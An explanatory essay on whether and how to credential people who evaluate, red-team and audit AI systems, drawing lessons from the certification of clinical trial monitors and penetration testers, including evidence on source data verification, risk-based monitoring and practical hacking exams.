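# Credentials for People Who Evaluate AI Systems, and What Other New Professions Teach About Them

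## What a credential is and how it can fail

A professional credential is a statement by someone else that its holder is fit to do a certain kind of work. Doctors, electricians and accountants have had credentials for generations, but people who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems mostly have not. The case for giving them one starts with how hard it is for others to check their work. When a company hires an outside firm to test its AI model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards, customers, insurers and governments have to decide whether to believe the firm's report, and few of them could repeat the tests.

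They have reasons to hesitate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of AI companies rest on public information and public products. When a developer grants deeper access, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms outsiders rarely see, and it can influence when the test happens, what it covers and whether the results are released. A credential would show whether the tester knew how to run the tests, but it would change none of these conditions.

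Three job titles recur in this field. An AI evaluator measures what a system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. A red-teamer is an evaluator who tries to make the system fail or cause harm in order to expose its weaknesses. An AI auditor, who may be a person or a firm, checks a system or its developer (the auditee) against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. When the auditor is an outside party, that conclusion is called assurance. One person may do all three jobs, but they require different skills. A skilled red-teamer may not know how to judge whether a company's incident records satisfy its written policy, so readers can't tell from a general certificate in "AI auditing" which of these skills its holder has.

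### Licence, certification, registration, accreditation

A licence is legal permission that a person or firm must have to do certain work. American physicians need one from their state, a requirement the Supreme Court upheld in 1889. Certification is a statement by a body, usually private, that a person has met a set standard of knowledge or skill. A physician may also hold a specialist certificate from a private board, which hospitals value, but it gives no legal right to practise. Registration is entry on an official list and may involve no test of skill. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) gives the example of construction contractors, who in many places need only give the state their name, address and services before starting work.

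Accreditation applies to organisations. A body checks the competence of a certifier, laboratory or audit firm and approves it. ANSI's *Global Trends in the Certification of Persons* reports a 2024 survey of 49 accreditation bodies. The American body ANAB had accredited 90 certifiers of people, the most of any body surveyed, while four-fifths of the 49 had each accredited ten or fewer.

A credential's name does not reliably show what kind of credential it is. A "certified nurse aide" cannot do the job in a federally regulated nursing home without the certificate, so the National Governors Association counts the certificate as a licence. Many states call a teacher's licence a certification. Experts also define the terms differently. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Will I need a license or certification for my job?* (2016) distinguishes licences, which governments issue, from certifications,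 which private bodies issue. The governors' association also recognises "state certification", under which anyone may do the work but only approved people may use the title. In practice, a credential is a licence if people who work without it face a fine or a court order.

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, about 22 percent of employed Americans held a licence in 2015, and only 3 percent held a certification but no licence. In computing and mathematical jobs, the category closest to AI evaluation, the share with only a certification was almost 9 percent. Private certificates are common in computing, and many are tied to one vendor's products.

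### The life of a credential

A well-run certification goes through seven steps. The payments below are the usual arrangement; a government or a charity sometimes covers the early ones.

| Step | Who acts | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Job analysis | The certifier, with a panel or survey of practitioners | The certifier, against future fees |
| Written standard | The scheme's owner: the certifier, a government or another body | The owner |
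| Assessment | Examiners whom the certifier appoints | The candidate or an employer |
| Award | The certifier | The same examination fee covers it |
| Renewal | The holder applies and the certifier decides | The holder or an employer |
| Complaint | Anyone may complain; the certifier investigates | The certifier |
| Revocation | The certifier | The certifier, which also loses the renewal fees |

A job analysis is a structured study of what practitioners do, used to decide what an examination should cover. If a job analysis found that AI evaluators spend half their time working out whether a model failed a task or the testing software broke, an examination that left this out would miss half of the job. The National Commission for Certifying Agencies accredits certification programmes in the United States. Its *Standards for the Accreditation of Certification Programs* (2021) requires a programme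 to publish a summary of its job analysis but lets it keep the detailed report private.

The written standard turns that study into criteria. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main international rules for certifiers of people. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2025), the final draft of the latest revision of those rules, defines the scope of a certification as the specific jobs, roles or functions that a certified person can perform competently. Assessment then has to show that a candidate meets the criteria. The examination may be written, oral, practical or observational. ISO wants it to be valid, meaning that evidence shows it measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliable, meaning that scores do not depend on the date, the place or the examiner. An examination can easily be reliable without being valid. Multiple-choice papers, for example, can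 produce very consistent scores even if they measure the wrong thing.

An organisation that certifies people may be tempted to sell them training too. ISO allows this but classes it as a threat to impartiality, even when a related organisation provides the training. The certifier must keep training and certification independent, must not suggest that buying the course makes the certificate easier or cheaper to get, and must not let trainers examine their own pupils unless it can show how it controls the conflict of interest.

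A certifier should award a credential solely on the basis of a passed assessment, and may not hand the decision to anyone else. However, the National Commission for Certifying Agencies notes that the experts who write a programme's first examination commonly receive the credential without sitting it. This is reasonable because they have seen the answers, but it means that the first holders in a new profession are partly self-selected.

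The rules require less once a certificate has been awarded. Certificates expire, and renewal should confirm that the holder is still competent. Between renewals, a certifier can comply with the international standard without monitoring how holders perform, because surveillance, ISO's term for this periodic monitoring, is optional. A certifier that does no surveillance relies on complaints. Any person or organisation may complain, but someone must first notice bad work, and a client who cannot judge an evaluation will seldom complain about one. Revoking a certificate removes only the title, so the holder can keep working without it, whereas someone whose licence is revoked must stop.

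The last column of the table also matters for trust, because certifiers earn money from candidates and holders and spend it on investigations and expulsions. A certifier can earn money when candidates fail, since they often pay to try again, but a certificate that few people can obtain has a small market.

### Why buyers want one

The standard economic argument comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which takes used cars as its example. Suppose cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. Each owner knows their car's quality and values the car at that number. Buyers value each car at 1.5 times its quality but cannot tell how good any particular car is. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer is then worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. Lowering the price does not help, because the best remaining cars leave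 the market with each cut. At every price *p*, the average quality on offer is *p*/2, which is worth only three-quarters of *p* to a buyer. No cars are sold, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

Careful evaluators are in the same position as sellers of good cars. Thorough testing takes longer than a quick pass with standard questions, but if readers cannot tell the two reports apart, the thorough firm cannot charge more. Akerlof listed institutions that counteract this problem, including guarantees, brand names, licensing and certification. Guarantees and brands work best when customers find out fairly soon that a product is bad. A dangerous ability that an evaluator misses in an AI model may surface years later or never, so licensing and certification matter more.

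The analogy fails in one respect, because Akerlof's buyers wanted a good car, while a developer buying an AI evaluation may be content with a lenient examiner. The people who need the evaluation to be good are outsiders who don't pay for it. Certification can show them that an evaluator is competent, but it gives the developer no reason to pick the most rigorous one.

Akerlof did not settle how high a standard should be. Leland addressed this in a 1979 paper on minimum quality standards, and the blog Healthcare Economist explains the mechanics. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Better suppliers have better-paid alternatives, so a given price attracts only those below some cut-off, say 0.8, and their average quality is 0.4. Excluding everyone below 0.3 raises the average to 0.55 but reduces the number of suppliers by three-eighths (the full model also accounts for the resulting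 change in price). Whether buyers are better off depends on which effect is larger. A minimum standard helps most when buyers care a great deal about quality, when they keep buying even if the price rises, and when extra quality is cheap to supply. AI evaluation plausibly meets the first condition, and the second too if a law compels the audit. The third looks doubtful while skilled evaluators are scarce.

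In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger accepted that markets where buyers cannot judge quality tend to fill with low-quality suppliers, but denied that this is enough to justify a licence. Leland's conclusion that licensing will always be desirable depends on the assumption that better suppliers give up more by staying in the market, and it no longer holds under the opposite assumption. Leland's assumption is probably closer to the truth for AI evaluators, since AI developers can hire the best of them away. But Metzger is still right that showing buyers cannot judge quality does not show that a particular standard will help them.

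### Why incumbents want one

Leland's other result was that a profession that sets its own minimum standard is likely to set it too high. Each increase removes competitors, which lets existing members charge more.

In North Carolina, for example, dentists began offering teeth whitening in the early 1990s, and non-dentists later sold the service for much less. The state's dental board ordered the non-dentists to stop. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, charged that the orders made whitening harder to get and more expensive, and an administrative judge found in 2011 that they tended to harm competition. Commissioner Rosch, writing for the FTC in *In the Matter of the North Carolina Board of Dental Examiners*, noted that by law six of the board's eight members had to be practising dentists. The Supreme Court agreed with the FTC in 2015. According to Faegre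 Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners*, the Court held that when a state lets active market participants regulate their own market, they are exempt from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises them.

The costs go beyond dentistry. The R Street Institute's *New White House report gives states a license to deregulate*, from a think tank that favours lighter regulation, cites studies in which licensing raised prices by 3 to 16 percent, and others that found no effect on quality in occupations from floristry to teaching. The White House report it discusses suggested certification as an alternative. Leland also allowed that certification might work better than licensing, because buyers can still hire a cheaper, uncertified supplier. But once a law or a few large customers require a private certificate, it shuts people out much as a licence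 does.

### Capture and box-ticking

Credentials fail in two main ways, capture and box-ticking, which need different remedies. Capture happens when the people a standard is supposed to check, or those who profit from selling it, control the standard or its enforcement. Box-ticking happens when people meet the written requirement without achieving its purpose.

Capture can raise a standard or lower it. Incumbents want strict requirements, as the dentists did, while auditees and sellers of certificates often want loose ones. The National Commission for Certifying Agencies' examples of "undue influence" on a certification board include limiting the number of certificate holders and lowering or raising the established requirements. Its main structural defence is a modest requirement that the board have at least one voting member who represents the public, preferably someone who has never been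 in the profession and has earned no income from it in the previous five years.

From outside, both failures look like a certified person doing poor work. We can tell them apart by asking who gains from the failure, and then whether an honest, well-paid certifier with no stake in the result would still fail.

Suppose a certificate in AI red-teaming has an exam of sixty multiple-choice questions, which people pass by memorising the names of attacks they could not carry out. If the certifier is independent and the questions are the best it could devise, this is box-ticking. Nobody in particular gains, and a more honest certifier would do no better, so the remedy is a different exam. Now suppose the certifier has a good practical exam but sets the pass mark very low because its parent company sells the preparation course and advertises the pass rate. This is capture. The parent company gains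 from the low pass mark, which an honest certifier would raise, and a better exam would not fix the problem.

Sometimes the answers to the two questions suggest different repairs. A certifier may profit from an easy examination in a skill that nobody yet knows how to examine. A certifier with nothing to gain would still issue a useless certificate, so the scheme needs both a change in incentives and a better test. The second question is hypothetical, and the best evidence on it is usually whether a certifier with different funding has managed to test the same skill. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI auditing could decline into a "checkbox exercise", and they propose an accreditation programme for auditors and an "auditor of auditors" with power to revoke accreditation. Such an overseer can discipline auditors who yield to pressure, but it can do much less about tests that measure the wrong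 thing. For the most demanding audits, the same proposal calls for research into methods that do not yet exist.

### Three professions to compare

Other occupations have already been through parts of this, and three of them are especially useful for comparison.

Clinical trial monitors visit the hospitals and clinics that run drug trials, usually on behalf of the company paying for the trial. They check that staff follow the protocol and that the reported data match the patients' records. Their history is relevant to job analysis because they had to work out what the job consisted of before anyone could test people on it.

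Penetration testers break into computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. Some of their certificates require candidates to break into practice machines within a time limit, which makes the field useful for studying practical examinations.

Sustainability auditors inspect factories, farms and other sites for unsafe working conditions, pollution and other breaches of codes or legal limits. Site operators have often chosen and paid their own auditors, and researchers have measured how the findings change when this arrangement changes.

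## How clinical trial monitors defined their job

A drug trial usually runs at many hospitals and clinics, called sites, at once. The sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, writes a protocol that sets out whom the sites may enrol, how they treat patients and what they measure. Most of the doctors and nurses at the sites don't work for the sponsor, so it sends monitors to check on them. A monitor's formal title is clinical research associate.

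### What happens on a site visit

A monitor usually makes the first visit to a site before it enrols any patients. *Hand-suture versus stapling for closure of loop ileostomy* (2011), the plan for a German surgical trial, describes a typical first visit. The monitor delivers the file in which the site will keep its trial documents and trains the staff in the trial's procedures, then stays in touch by phone and email. On later visits, the monitor checks the records for each patient's consent, eligibility, treatment and main results, and for serious adverse events such as a death or an emergency admission.

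The Association of Clinical Research Professionals (ACRP), which certifies monitors, lists 39 tasks in its *2024 Examination Content Outline*. They include checking that the site stores the trial drug properly and keeps its equipment calibrated, and reporting suspected fraud.

Monitors have traditionally spent much of their time at trial sites on source data verification. Site staff copy the values the sponsor needs from the patient's hospital record, known as the source, into a case report form, and the monitor compares the two value by value. If a nurse wrote a blood pressure of 148 in the record and a colleague typed 184 into the form, the monitor raises a query, the site corrects the form, and the monitor closes the query.

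Checking trial data against medical records is slow. In *Evaluation of source data verification in a multicentre cancer trial (PROTECT)* (Lane, Davis and colleagues, 2013), two experienced data managers needed an average of 51 minutes per patient, and one difficulty was knowing how to interpret the records. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* (2019) describes a cancer trial in which this checking had to be done late, to support an application to market the drug. Monitors spent 594 working days at 63 sites and raised 3,253 queries.

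Source data verification catches copying errors. But if a nurse misreads a gauge, the notes and the form will show the same wrong value, and the monitor will pass it. A matching value also doesn't show that the site took the measurement on the right day, or that the patient was eligible for the trial. Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues contrast verification with source data review in *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (2014). In source data review, the monitor reads the records to judge whether the site is following the protocol and documenting its work adequately.

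The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common rules, said in its Good Clinical Practice guideline, E6, that trials generally need on-site monitoring, but no regulator required sponsors to verify every value. *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018) says that this guidance and some well-known fraud cases made visits standard in industry trials from the 1990s, and that many sponsors aimed to check all of the data.

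### From job to certificate

The certificates date from the same decade. ACRP (2026) reports that more than 45,000 people have earned one of its certificates since 1992. The Society of Clinical Research Associates (SOCRA) introduced its exam in 1995. SOCRA's *Candidate Handbook* (2026) says the society changed the title "Certified Clinical Research Associate" to "Certified Clinical Research Professional" in 2000 because candidates had many job titles. The certificate covers both monitors and the site coordinators whose work monitors check, so a sponsor cannot tell from it whether the holder has ever monitored a trial. ACRP has a separate exam for monitors.

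Neither certificate is a licence. Sonstein, Seltzer and colleagues noted in *Moving from Compliance to Competency* (2014) that regulations did not require certification, and that in most countries any licensed doctor could lead a trial without research training or experience.

Candidates qualify for the exams mainly by hours worked. ACRP's *Certified Clinical Research Associate Certification Handbook* of 2019 required 3,000 hours of monitoring from people with a bachelor's degree and up to 6,000 from those who had only finished high school. ACRP (2024) now requires 3,000 hours from everyone, about a year and a half of full-time work, and halves this for people who hold another of its certificates or have completed an accredited course. SOCRA requires two years of full-time work within the past five years, or 3,500 part-time hours, with a shorter route for graduates in clinical research.

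Hours are easy to count, but they only show that somebody employed the candidate. The 2019 handbook let candidates write their own job descriptions if a former employer would not supply one. It was stricter about independence, requiring that a monitor neither report to the doctor in charge of the site nor be able to alter the site's data. An hours rule also means that people have to do the work uncertified before they can apply, so the certificate cannot control who enters the job.

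ACRP's exam has 125 multiple-choice questions and SOCRA's has 130. SOCRA builds most of its questions around short scenarios, but neither exam has a practical part in which candidates work through patients' records. The National Commission for Certifying Agencies has accredited both.

Universities, employers and professional societies meanwhile wrote their own lists of what people in clinical research should know. In 2013 many of them met at Harvard's Multi-Regional Clinical Trials Center and set up the Joint Task Force for Clinical Trial Competency to merge the lists. According to Sonstein and colleagues, the group collected the existing statements, sorted them into eight domains and reworded them to remove duplicates. The current version from the MRCT Center has 47 statements, each defined at three levels. On eligibility, for example, a person at the lowest level can pick out the entry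 criteria in sample cases, one at the middle level can spot breaches of the criteria during an audit, and one at the top level can plan how a new trial will avoid them.

Merging lists is a sensible way to reach agreement, but it preserves any mistake that all the lists share. ACRP's *Core Competency Framework for Clinical Study Monitoring* (2021), which adapted the task force's framework to monitoring, has the same limitation. An industry group drafted it, and ten senior people from the companies that employ monitors supervised the work. These companies are sponsors and the contract research organisations that run trials for them. ACRP promised to update the framework so that it kept "accurately representing practice".

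### What a job analysis can establish

SOCRA's latest job analysis, from 2024, illustrates the method. A panel of nine professionals from the United States, Canada and Britain revised the previous list of tasks and settled on 18. SOCRA sent a survey to more than 50,000 people, asking them to rate each task's importance from 1 to 5 and estimate how often they did it. It received 1,188 usable responses. Every task's average rating was at least "important", so the panel kept all 18. Seven respondents suggested tasks they thought were missing, but the panel added none of them. The panel used the ratings to weight the exam 40 percent toward starting a study, 50 percent toward running it and 10 percent toward closing it.

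The usable response rate was below 2.4 percent (elsewhere the handbook says that over 4,000 people took part). SOCRA admits that the rate was low but argues that 1,188 responses gave ample statistical power. Power only protects against chance, not against the bias that would arise if people who answer a certifier's survey value the listed tasks more than people who ignore it. The panel judged the sample representative because it resembled the respondents to the 2017 survey, but those respondents had also chosen to answer.

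ACRP works in much the same way. It includes tasks in the outline if most respondents call them essential, and gives more questions to the more frequent or critical ones. Certified practitioners write the questions and must support each correct answer with a citation, in practice to an ICH guideline. ACRP then tries each question on hundreds of candidates and sets it aside if, for instance, people who do well on the rest of the exam tend to get it wrong.

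This procedure ties the exam to the job and stops examiners from testing whatever interests them, but it doesn't require anyone to find out whether a task works. A survey can show that monitors spend their days comparing forms with records and consider this important, but not that the comparison makes patients safer or results more reliable, because the respondents rarely see what would have happened without it. How often monitors do a task is particularly poor evidence that it works, since they may do it often only because sponsors demand it. Trying out the questions doesn't help either, because it compares the answers to one question with the answers to the others, and practitioners with the same beliefs wrote all the questions.

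### Whether checking every value helps

Source data verification is a good test case because researchers eventually measured its effects. Sheetz and colleagues did so for TransCelerate, a non-profit whose members are drug companies. They analysed 1,168 completed trials from 53 sponsors in a database belonging to the software company Medidata. In the median trial, source data verification led sites to correct 1.1 percent of the values they had entered. All corrections, including those prompted by automatic checks, came to 3.7 percent.

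For these figures, they counted a correction as a result of verification if it followed a monitor's query, or if it came soon after the monitor had verified the data from that patient visit and nobody else had raised a query. They could not separate the effect of verification from that of source data review, or tell trivial values from vital ones.

Visits seemed to matter more for adverse events. Software that flags an empty blood pressure field may still miss a stroke that nobody reported. Sites entered a median of 7.5 percent of adverse events within a day of a monitor's check and 11.8 percent within a week, so monitors probably prompted some of these reports. For serious events, the figures were only 1.7 and 3.6 percent.

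Sheetz and colleagues also looked at 1,376 major or critical problems that company auditors had found. About 11 percent related to verification and 39 percent to source data review. The researchers took this as a reason to shift monitors' time from comparing values to reading records. This part of their evidence is weaker than it looks, because sponsors had traditionally verified most of their data, so auditors could be expected to find few copying errors even if verification worked very well. The researchers also worked for drug companies, which pay for monitoring, and for Medidata, which sells technology for running trials.

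Independent trialists reached a similar view of copying errors. *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues, 2012) compared data from a trial of 533 patients before and after complete verification. Most of the errors were random and spread evenly between the treatment groups, and correcting them did not change the main conclusions. Complete verification also missed four ineligible patients.

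### Risk-based monitoring

The alternative is risk-based monitoring. Before the trial starts, the sponsor decides which data and procedures matter most for patients' safety and for the result. Monitors concentrate on those, and staff at the sponsor's office check incoming data for sites that seem unusual. In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration recommended that sponsors verify critical data for a sample of patients rather than checking everything. ICH also endorsed a risk-based approach in E6(R2), the 2016 revision of its guideline.

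The first full report of a trial comparing the effectiveness of monitoring strategies came only afterwards. *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) describes the ADAMON study, which randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 non-commercial trials to one of two strategies. At 104 sites, monitors verified all the data for every patient. At the other 109, they confirmed that every patient existed and had consented, but verified other key data for only a sample, which could be as small as a fifth of the patients. Verifying everything took 2.7 times as much time on site.

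Auditors who did not know which regime a site had followed then examined 1,618 patients' files for major violations. They found at least one violation for 64.2 percent of patients at the extensively monitored sites and 59.2 percent at the others. Adjusting for differences between trials and sites left almost no difference between the regimes. The 95 percent confidence interval was consistent with a benefit from extensive monitoring of at most 8.2 percentage points.

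Both rates were far above the 5 to 10 percent the researchers had expected. Patients who joined a site later had no fewer violations than earlier ones, so sites did not seem to learn to avoid mistakes under either regime. Brosteanu and colleagues put much of the blame on protocols with needlessly complex or ambiguous rules, which a monitor cannot fix. Some of the violations were also minor in substance. Of 292 problems with consent, 180 concerned the date next to the patient's signature.

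Extensive monitoring did appear to have one advantage. Of the serious adverse events that sites reported late or not at all, sites never reported 18 percent under extensive monitoring and 31 percent under lighter monitoring. ADAMON also excluded high-risk trials and had no group of unmonitored sites, so it does not support abandoning visits.

OPTIMON, a French study, compared similar regimes in low- to intermediate-risk research. Together, the two studies provide moderately certain evidence that risk-based monitoring does not leave more major problems than extensive monitoring does. The evidence on other monitoring strategies is much more limited.

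One approach is to visit sites only when central data look worrying. Stenning and colleagues tested it in TEMPER, a study within three large cancer trials. The warning signs, or triggers, included missing forms, slow replies to queries and unusual numbers of serious adverse events. Each time a trial team chose a site with several triggers, the researchers paired it with a similar site that had few or none, and monitors visited both.

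Across 42 pairs, monitors found at least one new major or critical problem at 88.1 percent of the suspicious sites and 81.0 percent of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Many of the problems concerned re-consent, which means asking patients to sign again when information about the trial changes. Before the first analysis, a review committee had recommended also calculating the result without these problems. That calculation gave 85.7 and 59.5 percent, so the triggers did help somewhat in identifying sites with problems. Still, most of the sites that looked fine from the office had serious problems that only a visit revealed.

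Risk ratings can also mislead. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* (2017) covers 43 studies and reports fewer monitoring findings in the high-risk ones, perhaps because their organisers had planned them more carefully. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* (2024), a review, raises a more basic objection. It found no absolute measure of how accurate source data verification is. Nobody could say what share of real errors monitors catch, so a sponsor that cuts back on checking cannot estimate what it will miss. The old method became standard without good evidence, and regulators endorsed risk-based monitoring before anyone had published a full trial of it.

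### How the exams and courses kept up

The older of ACRP's exam outlines, the Academy of Clinical Research Professionals' *Certified Clinical Research Associate (CCRA®) Examination Detailed Content Outline*, took effect in January 2017 and drew on a 2015 job analysis.

| Subject (2024 name in brackets where it changed) | Share of exam, 2017 | Share of exam, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific concepts and research design | 12% | 12% |
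| Ethics and participant safety | 20% | 18% |
| Product development and regulation (regulatory requirements) | 10% | 14% |
| Clinical trial operations | 25% | 18% |
| Study and site management | 23% | 25% |
| Data management and informatics (data quality) | 10% | 13% |

ACRP's 2017 outline already included risk-based monitoring. In the 2024 outline, it is one of 60 knowledge statements. The newer outline also adds a line on "critical variables and critical processes", which a risk-based plan is supposed to protect, and keeps a line on source data verification and review. A candidate can learn all of these terms and still be unable to decide which checks a particular trial could safely drop.

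ICH then adopted a new version of the guideline, E6(R3), in January 2025. SOCRA began using it in exams a year later, according to The CRC Toolkit, an exam-preparation site. ACRP followed on 15 July 2026, after 100 experts reviewed its exam content. ACRP says the new version emphasises building quality into a trial's design and matching effort to risk, which is close to what Brosteanu and colleagues had recommended nine years earlier. Although ACRP had brought its timetable forward, its candidates took exams based on the old guideline for about 18 months after ICH replaced it.

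Practitioners' opinions can also lag behind changes in practice. In surveys summarised in *Appendix 4* of the 2024 review, Kunzi and colleagues found "persisting skepticism" in 2016 among European clinical research associates about data quality under risk-based monitoring. TEMPER suggests that this scepticism was partly justified. However, job analyses rely on ratings from people like these associates, and the ratings would be the same whether or not the scepticism was justified.

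Training in Good Clinical Practice looks more like box-ticking. Trial staff often have to repeat much the same course for different sponsors, and Sonstein and colleagues hoped that a shared framework would reduce this repetition. They also conceded that they had been unable to turn education and training into a measure of competence. ACRP's 2021 framework for monitors nevertheless has an entry called "training compliance", which does not mention what anyone has learned. An entry-level monitor meets it by completing and documenting the required training on time. More senior monitors must also mentor others or check that the team has complied.

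### What checklists are good for

Standard lists of tasks are still useful because they set a minimum. A certified monitor has at least had to study what a valid consent form contains and when a site must report a death. SOCRA claims little more than this for its certificate, which it says defines "a basic level of knowledge and experience".

Lists also make one person's work comparable with another's. ADAMON's auditors used a detailed manual for each trial that defined what counted as a major violation. Without it, comparing sites would have meant little. Brosteanu and colleagues also wanted to compare the auditors' findings with the monitors' earlier reports, but could do so only for consent, the one subject on which monitors had listed their findings patient by patient. On consent, monitors and auditors agreed in 73 percent of 1,402 cases. When monitors had reported no problem, auditors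 found one 7.8 percent of the time. Nobody could work out how much the monitors had missed on the other subjects.

A good checklist can replace source data verification. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of COVID-19 treatments in which monitors could not visit hospitals because of the pandemic. Instead, staff filled in a short daily checklist for each patient, covering common dangers such as a blood clot in the lung. After the trial arms had closed, one of the funders insisted on source data verification. Checkers went through the data of 333 of the 1,111 patients, changed 0.36 percent of the values and found two adverse events that the sites had missed. The exercise cost $6.1 million, or almost $5,000 for each changed value, and did not change any of the trial's conclusions.

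The trial had no comparison group without the daily checklist, so the checklist may not be the only reason the data were clean. It is still a useful example because doctors chose a few events that mattered, and staff had to look for them while the patient was in the hospital. In source data verification, monitors checked a patient's height as carefully as a heart attack, often months later.

### Certifying practice too early

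No one has shown that the certificates prolonged the habit of verifying everything, and sponsors' caution about regulators probably did more to prolong it. But the certification process had no way to correct the habit, because each part of it drew on existing practice. Candidates spent 3,000 hours doing the job as employers defined it, certified practitioners wrote the exam questions, and later surveys went to people who had prepared for earlier exams. Regulators, companies that wanted to spend less, and researchers who compared sites were the ones who challenged the habit.

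A young field takes a greater risk when it certifies its current practice, because less of that practice has been tested this way. If a certifier surveyed AI evaluators today, the most common tasks would tend to score well whether or not they uncover dangerous faults. An exam based on the survey would give employers a reason to train people in those tasks and certificate holders a reason to defend them. ACRP and SOCRA repeat their job analyses about every five to seven years, which would be a long time in AI.

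A certifier could reduce the risk by adding a column to the job analysis, next to each task's importance and frequency, for any evidence that the task finds faults that matter. Tasks without such evidence could stay in the exam, since newcomers have to know how their colleagues work, but the certifier would label them as conventions and review them first when better evidence arrived.

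## How penetration testers are examined

Penetration testers can earn some certificates through written exams like those for clinical trial monitors, but others require a practical exam.

### The work and its certificates

Suppose a penetration tester, working with the client's permission, finds a forgotten server that still has its factory password. The server holds a file with an administrator's login, which opens other machines, and by evening the tester can read the payroll. The tester then writes a report explaining how the client can block each step. In *CHECK penetration testing*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares the exercise to a health check that finds high blood pressure before it does any harm.

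Clients have trouble judging a penetration test, because a report that lists few weaknesses may mean that the system is secure or that the tester was poor. To address this, the British government set up CHECK, a scheme in which the National Cyber Security Centre approves firms to test government departments, other public bodies and critical national infrastructure. CHECK always required testers to pass an exam, but according to CREST's *CHECK Team Leader and Member requirements are changing*, private bodies provided the exams. The best known of these bodies is CREST, a non-profit founded in about 2006 whose members are security firms.

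Two other certificates come from companies that also sell training. EC-Council launched the Certified Ethical Hacker (CEH) in 2003, and the US Department of Defense accepts it for several types of job. OffSec, formerly Offensive Security, offers the Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP). Since November 2024, people who pass its exam have received both the OSCP, which lasts for life, and the OSCP+, which expires.

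| Exam | Time | What candidates do | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEH | 4 hours | Answer 125 multiple-choice questions | Pass mark of 60 to 85 percent, depending on the version of the paper |
| CREST Registered Tester | 2.5 hours | Attack practice systems and answer questions about them | Automatic |
| OSCP+ | 23 hours 45 minutes, then 24 hours to submit a report | Break into up to six machines | Points for each machine, if the report documents the attack |

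### Written papers and practical exams

The CEH exam has 125 questions and gives candidates just under two minutes for each. ANSI's *EC Council Certified Ethical Hacker* lists its subjects, which include reconnaissance and attacks on networks, websites and wireless systems. That many questions can cover all of these subjects, and a good candidate will not fail because of one unlucky topic. EC-Council also tries out each version of the exam on a sample group and sets a higher pass mark for easier versions, according to ECPI University's *About the Certified Ethical Hacker Exam (312-50)*.

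But the questions mostly test whether candidates recognise the right answer, not whether they can carry out an attack. EC-Council has a separate practical exam, with 20 challenges in six hours, but it is optional. Training Camp, which sells preparation courses, confirms in *What is CEH* that the basic certificate does not require it.

Candidates for the OSCP+ connect from their own computers to a small private network while a proctor watches remotely. OffSec awards 20 points for each of three separate machines, 10 for getting in as an ordinary user and 10 for gaining full control. Three more machines form a miniature company network worth 40 points. Candidates start there with an employee's username and password, like an attacker who has already stolen them.

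The pass mark is 70, so nobody can pass on the three separate machines alone. But a candidate who takes over the whole company network only needs to get into those three as an ordinary user. Two people with the same certificate may therefore have shown rather different skills. With so few machines, luck also matters more than it does in a 125-question exam.

Each machine contains text files that candidates can read only after breaking in. Candidates submit the contents of these files with screenshots, and write a report that would let a competent reader repeat every attack. OffSec cuts marks for poor documentation, sometimes to zero, and does not let candidates supply missing screenshots later. It also bans tools that exploit weaknesses automatically, because it wants to know whether candidates can exploit them on their own.

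CREST's Registered Tester exam falls between these two. CREST (2022) told candidates that its exams measure how well they perform the tasks of a real engagement, and stressed the ability to troubleshoot in an unfamiliar environment. Candidates now take the exam at a commercial test centre and cannot bring their own laptops or tools, which makes the exam easier to police but less like the job. Automatic marking is quick and consistent, but no examiner sees whether a candidate reached a correct answer by sound method or by guessing.

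Selling both the course and the exam creates the conflict of interest that ISO's rules for certifiers address. According to OffSec, until November 2024 people could earn up to 10 bonus points toward the OSCP, a seventh of the pass mark, by doing exercises in its course. OffSec dropped the bonus to make its exams fairer and more consistent with one another. EC-Council still waives its usual requirement of two years' work in information security for people who take its paid official training, though they must pass the same exam.

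### What a practical exam leaves out

NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) sets out the whole job, from the first meeting with the client to the deletion of test data. Much of this work does not arise on a practice network.

The job starts with scoping, which means agreeing what to attack, how, and for how long. The team leader must work out which tests would give a full picture of the system's weaknesses. If the client wants a test that would not help, for example because the project is at the wrong stage, the firm must explain this and suggest an alternative. If the client insists, the firm must record its advice in the report. Candidates in OffSec's exam instead receive a list of targets.

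Testers also need restraint. Under CHECK, they must not damage the system deliberately, must make all reasonable efforts to avoid damaging it by accident, and must clean up whatever they leave behind. When a client rules out attacking a critical component, testers have to assess it another way, such as by comparing its version number with lists of known flaws. A careless tester could take a hospital's patient records offline, but an OSCP+ candidate who crashes an exam machine can restore it with a click, up to 24 times, and can reset that limit once.

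Every machine in the exam can be broken into. Candidates know this, so they keep looking for a way in until they find one or run out of time. This means the exam doesn't test whether they can decide that a system is probably secure, or explain to a client how much confidence in the system a failed attack justifies. AI evaluators have to make the same judgments whenever a model fails to show a dangerous ability.

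OffSec candidates write their reports to prove that they carried out the attack. A CHECK report needs a summary for non-technical readers and a severity rating for each weakness that takes account of the damage it could do to the client and the protections already in place. It also has to propose a fix, and an alternative if the full fix would take too long.

Written questions can test some of this, but a multiple-choice question on scoping lists the right course of action among its options. On the job, a junior tester has to think of the objection and then raise it with an impatient client. Longer written answers test judgement better but take more work to mark. In its exam for red-team specialists, CREST gives multiple-choice results immediately but takes up to 20 days to return results for the written scenario.

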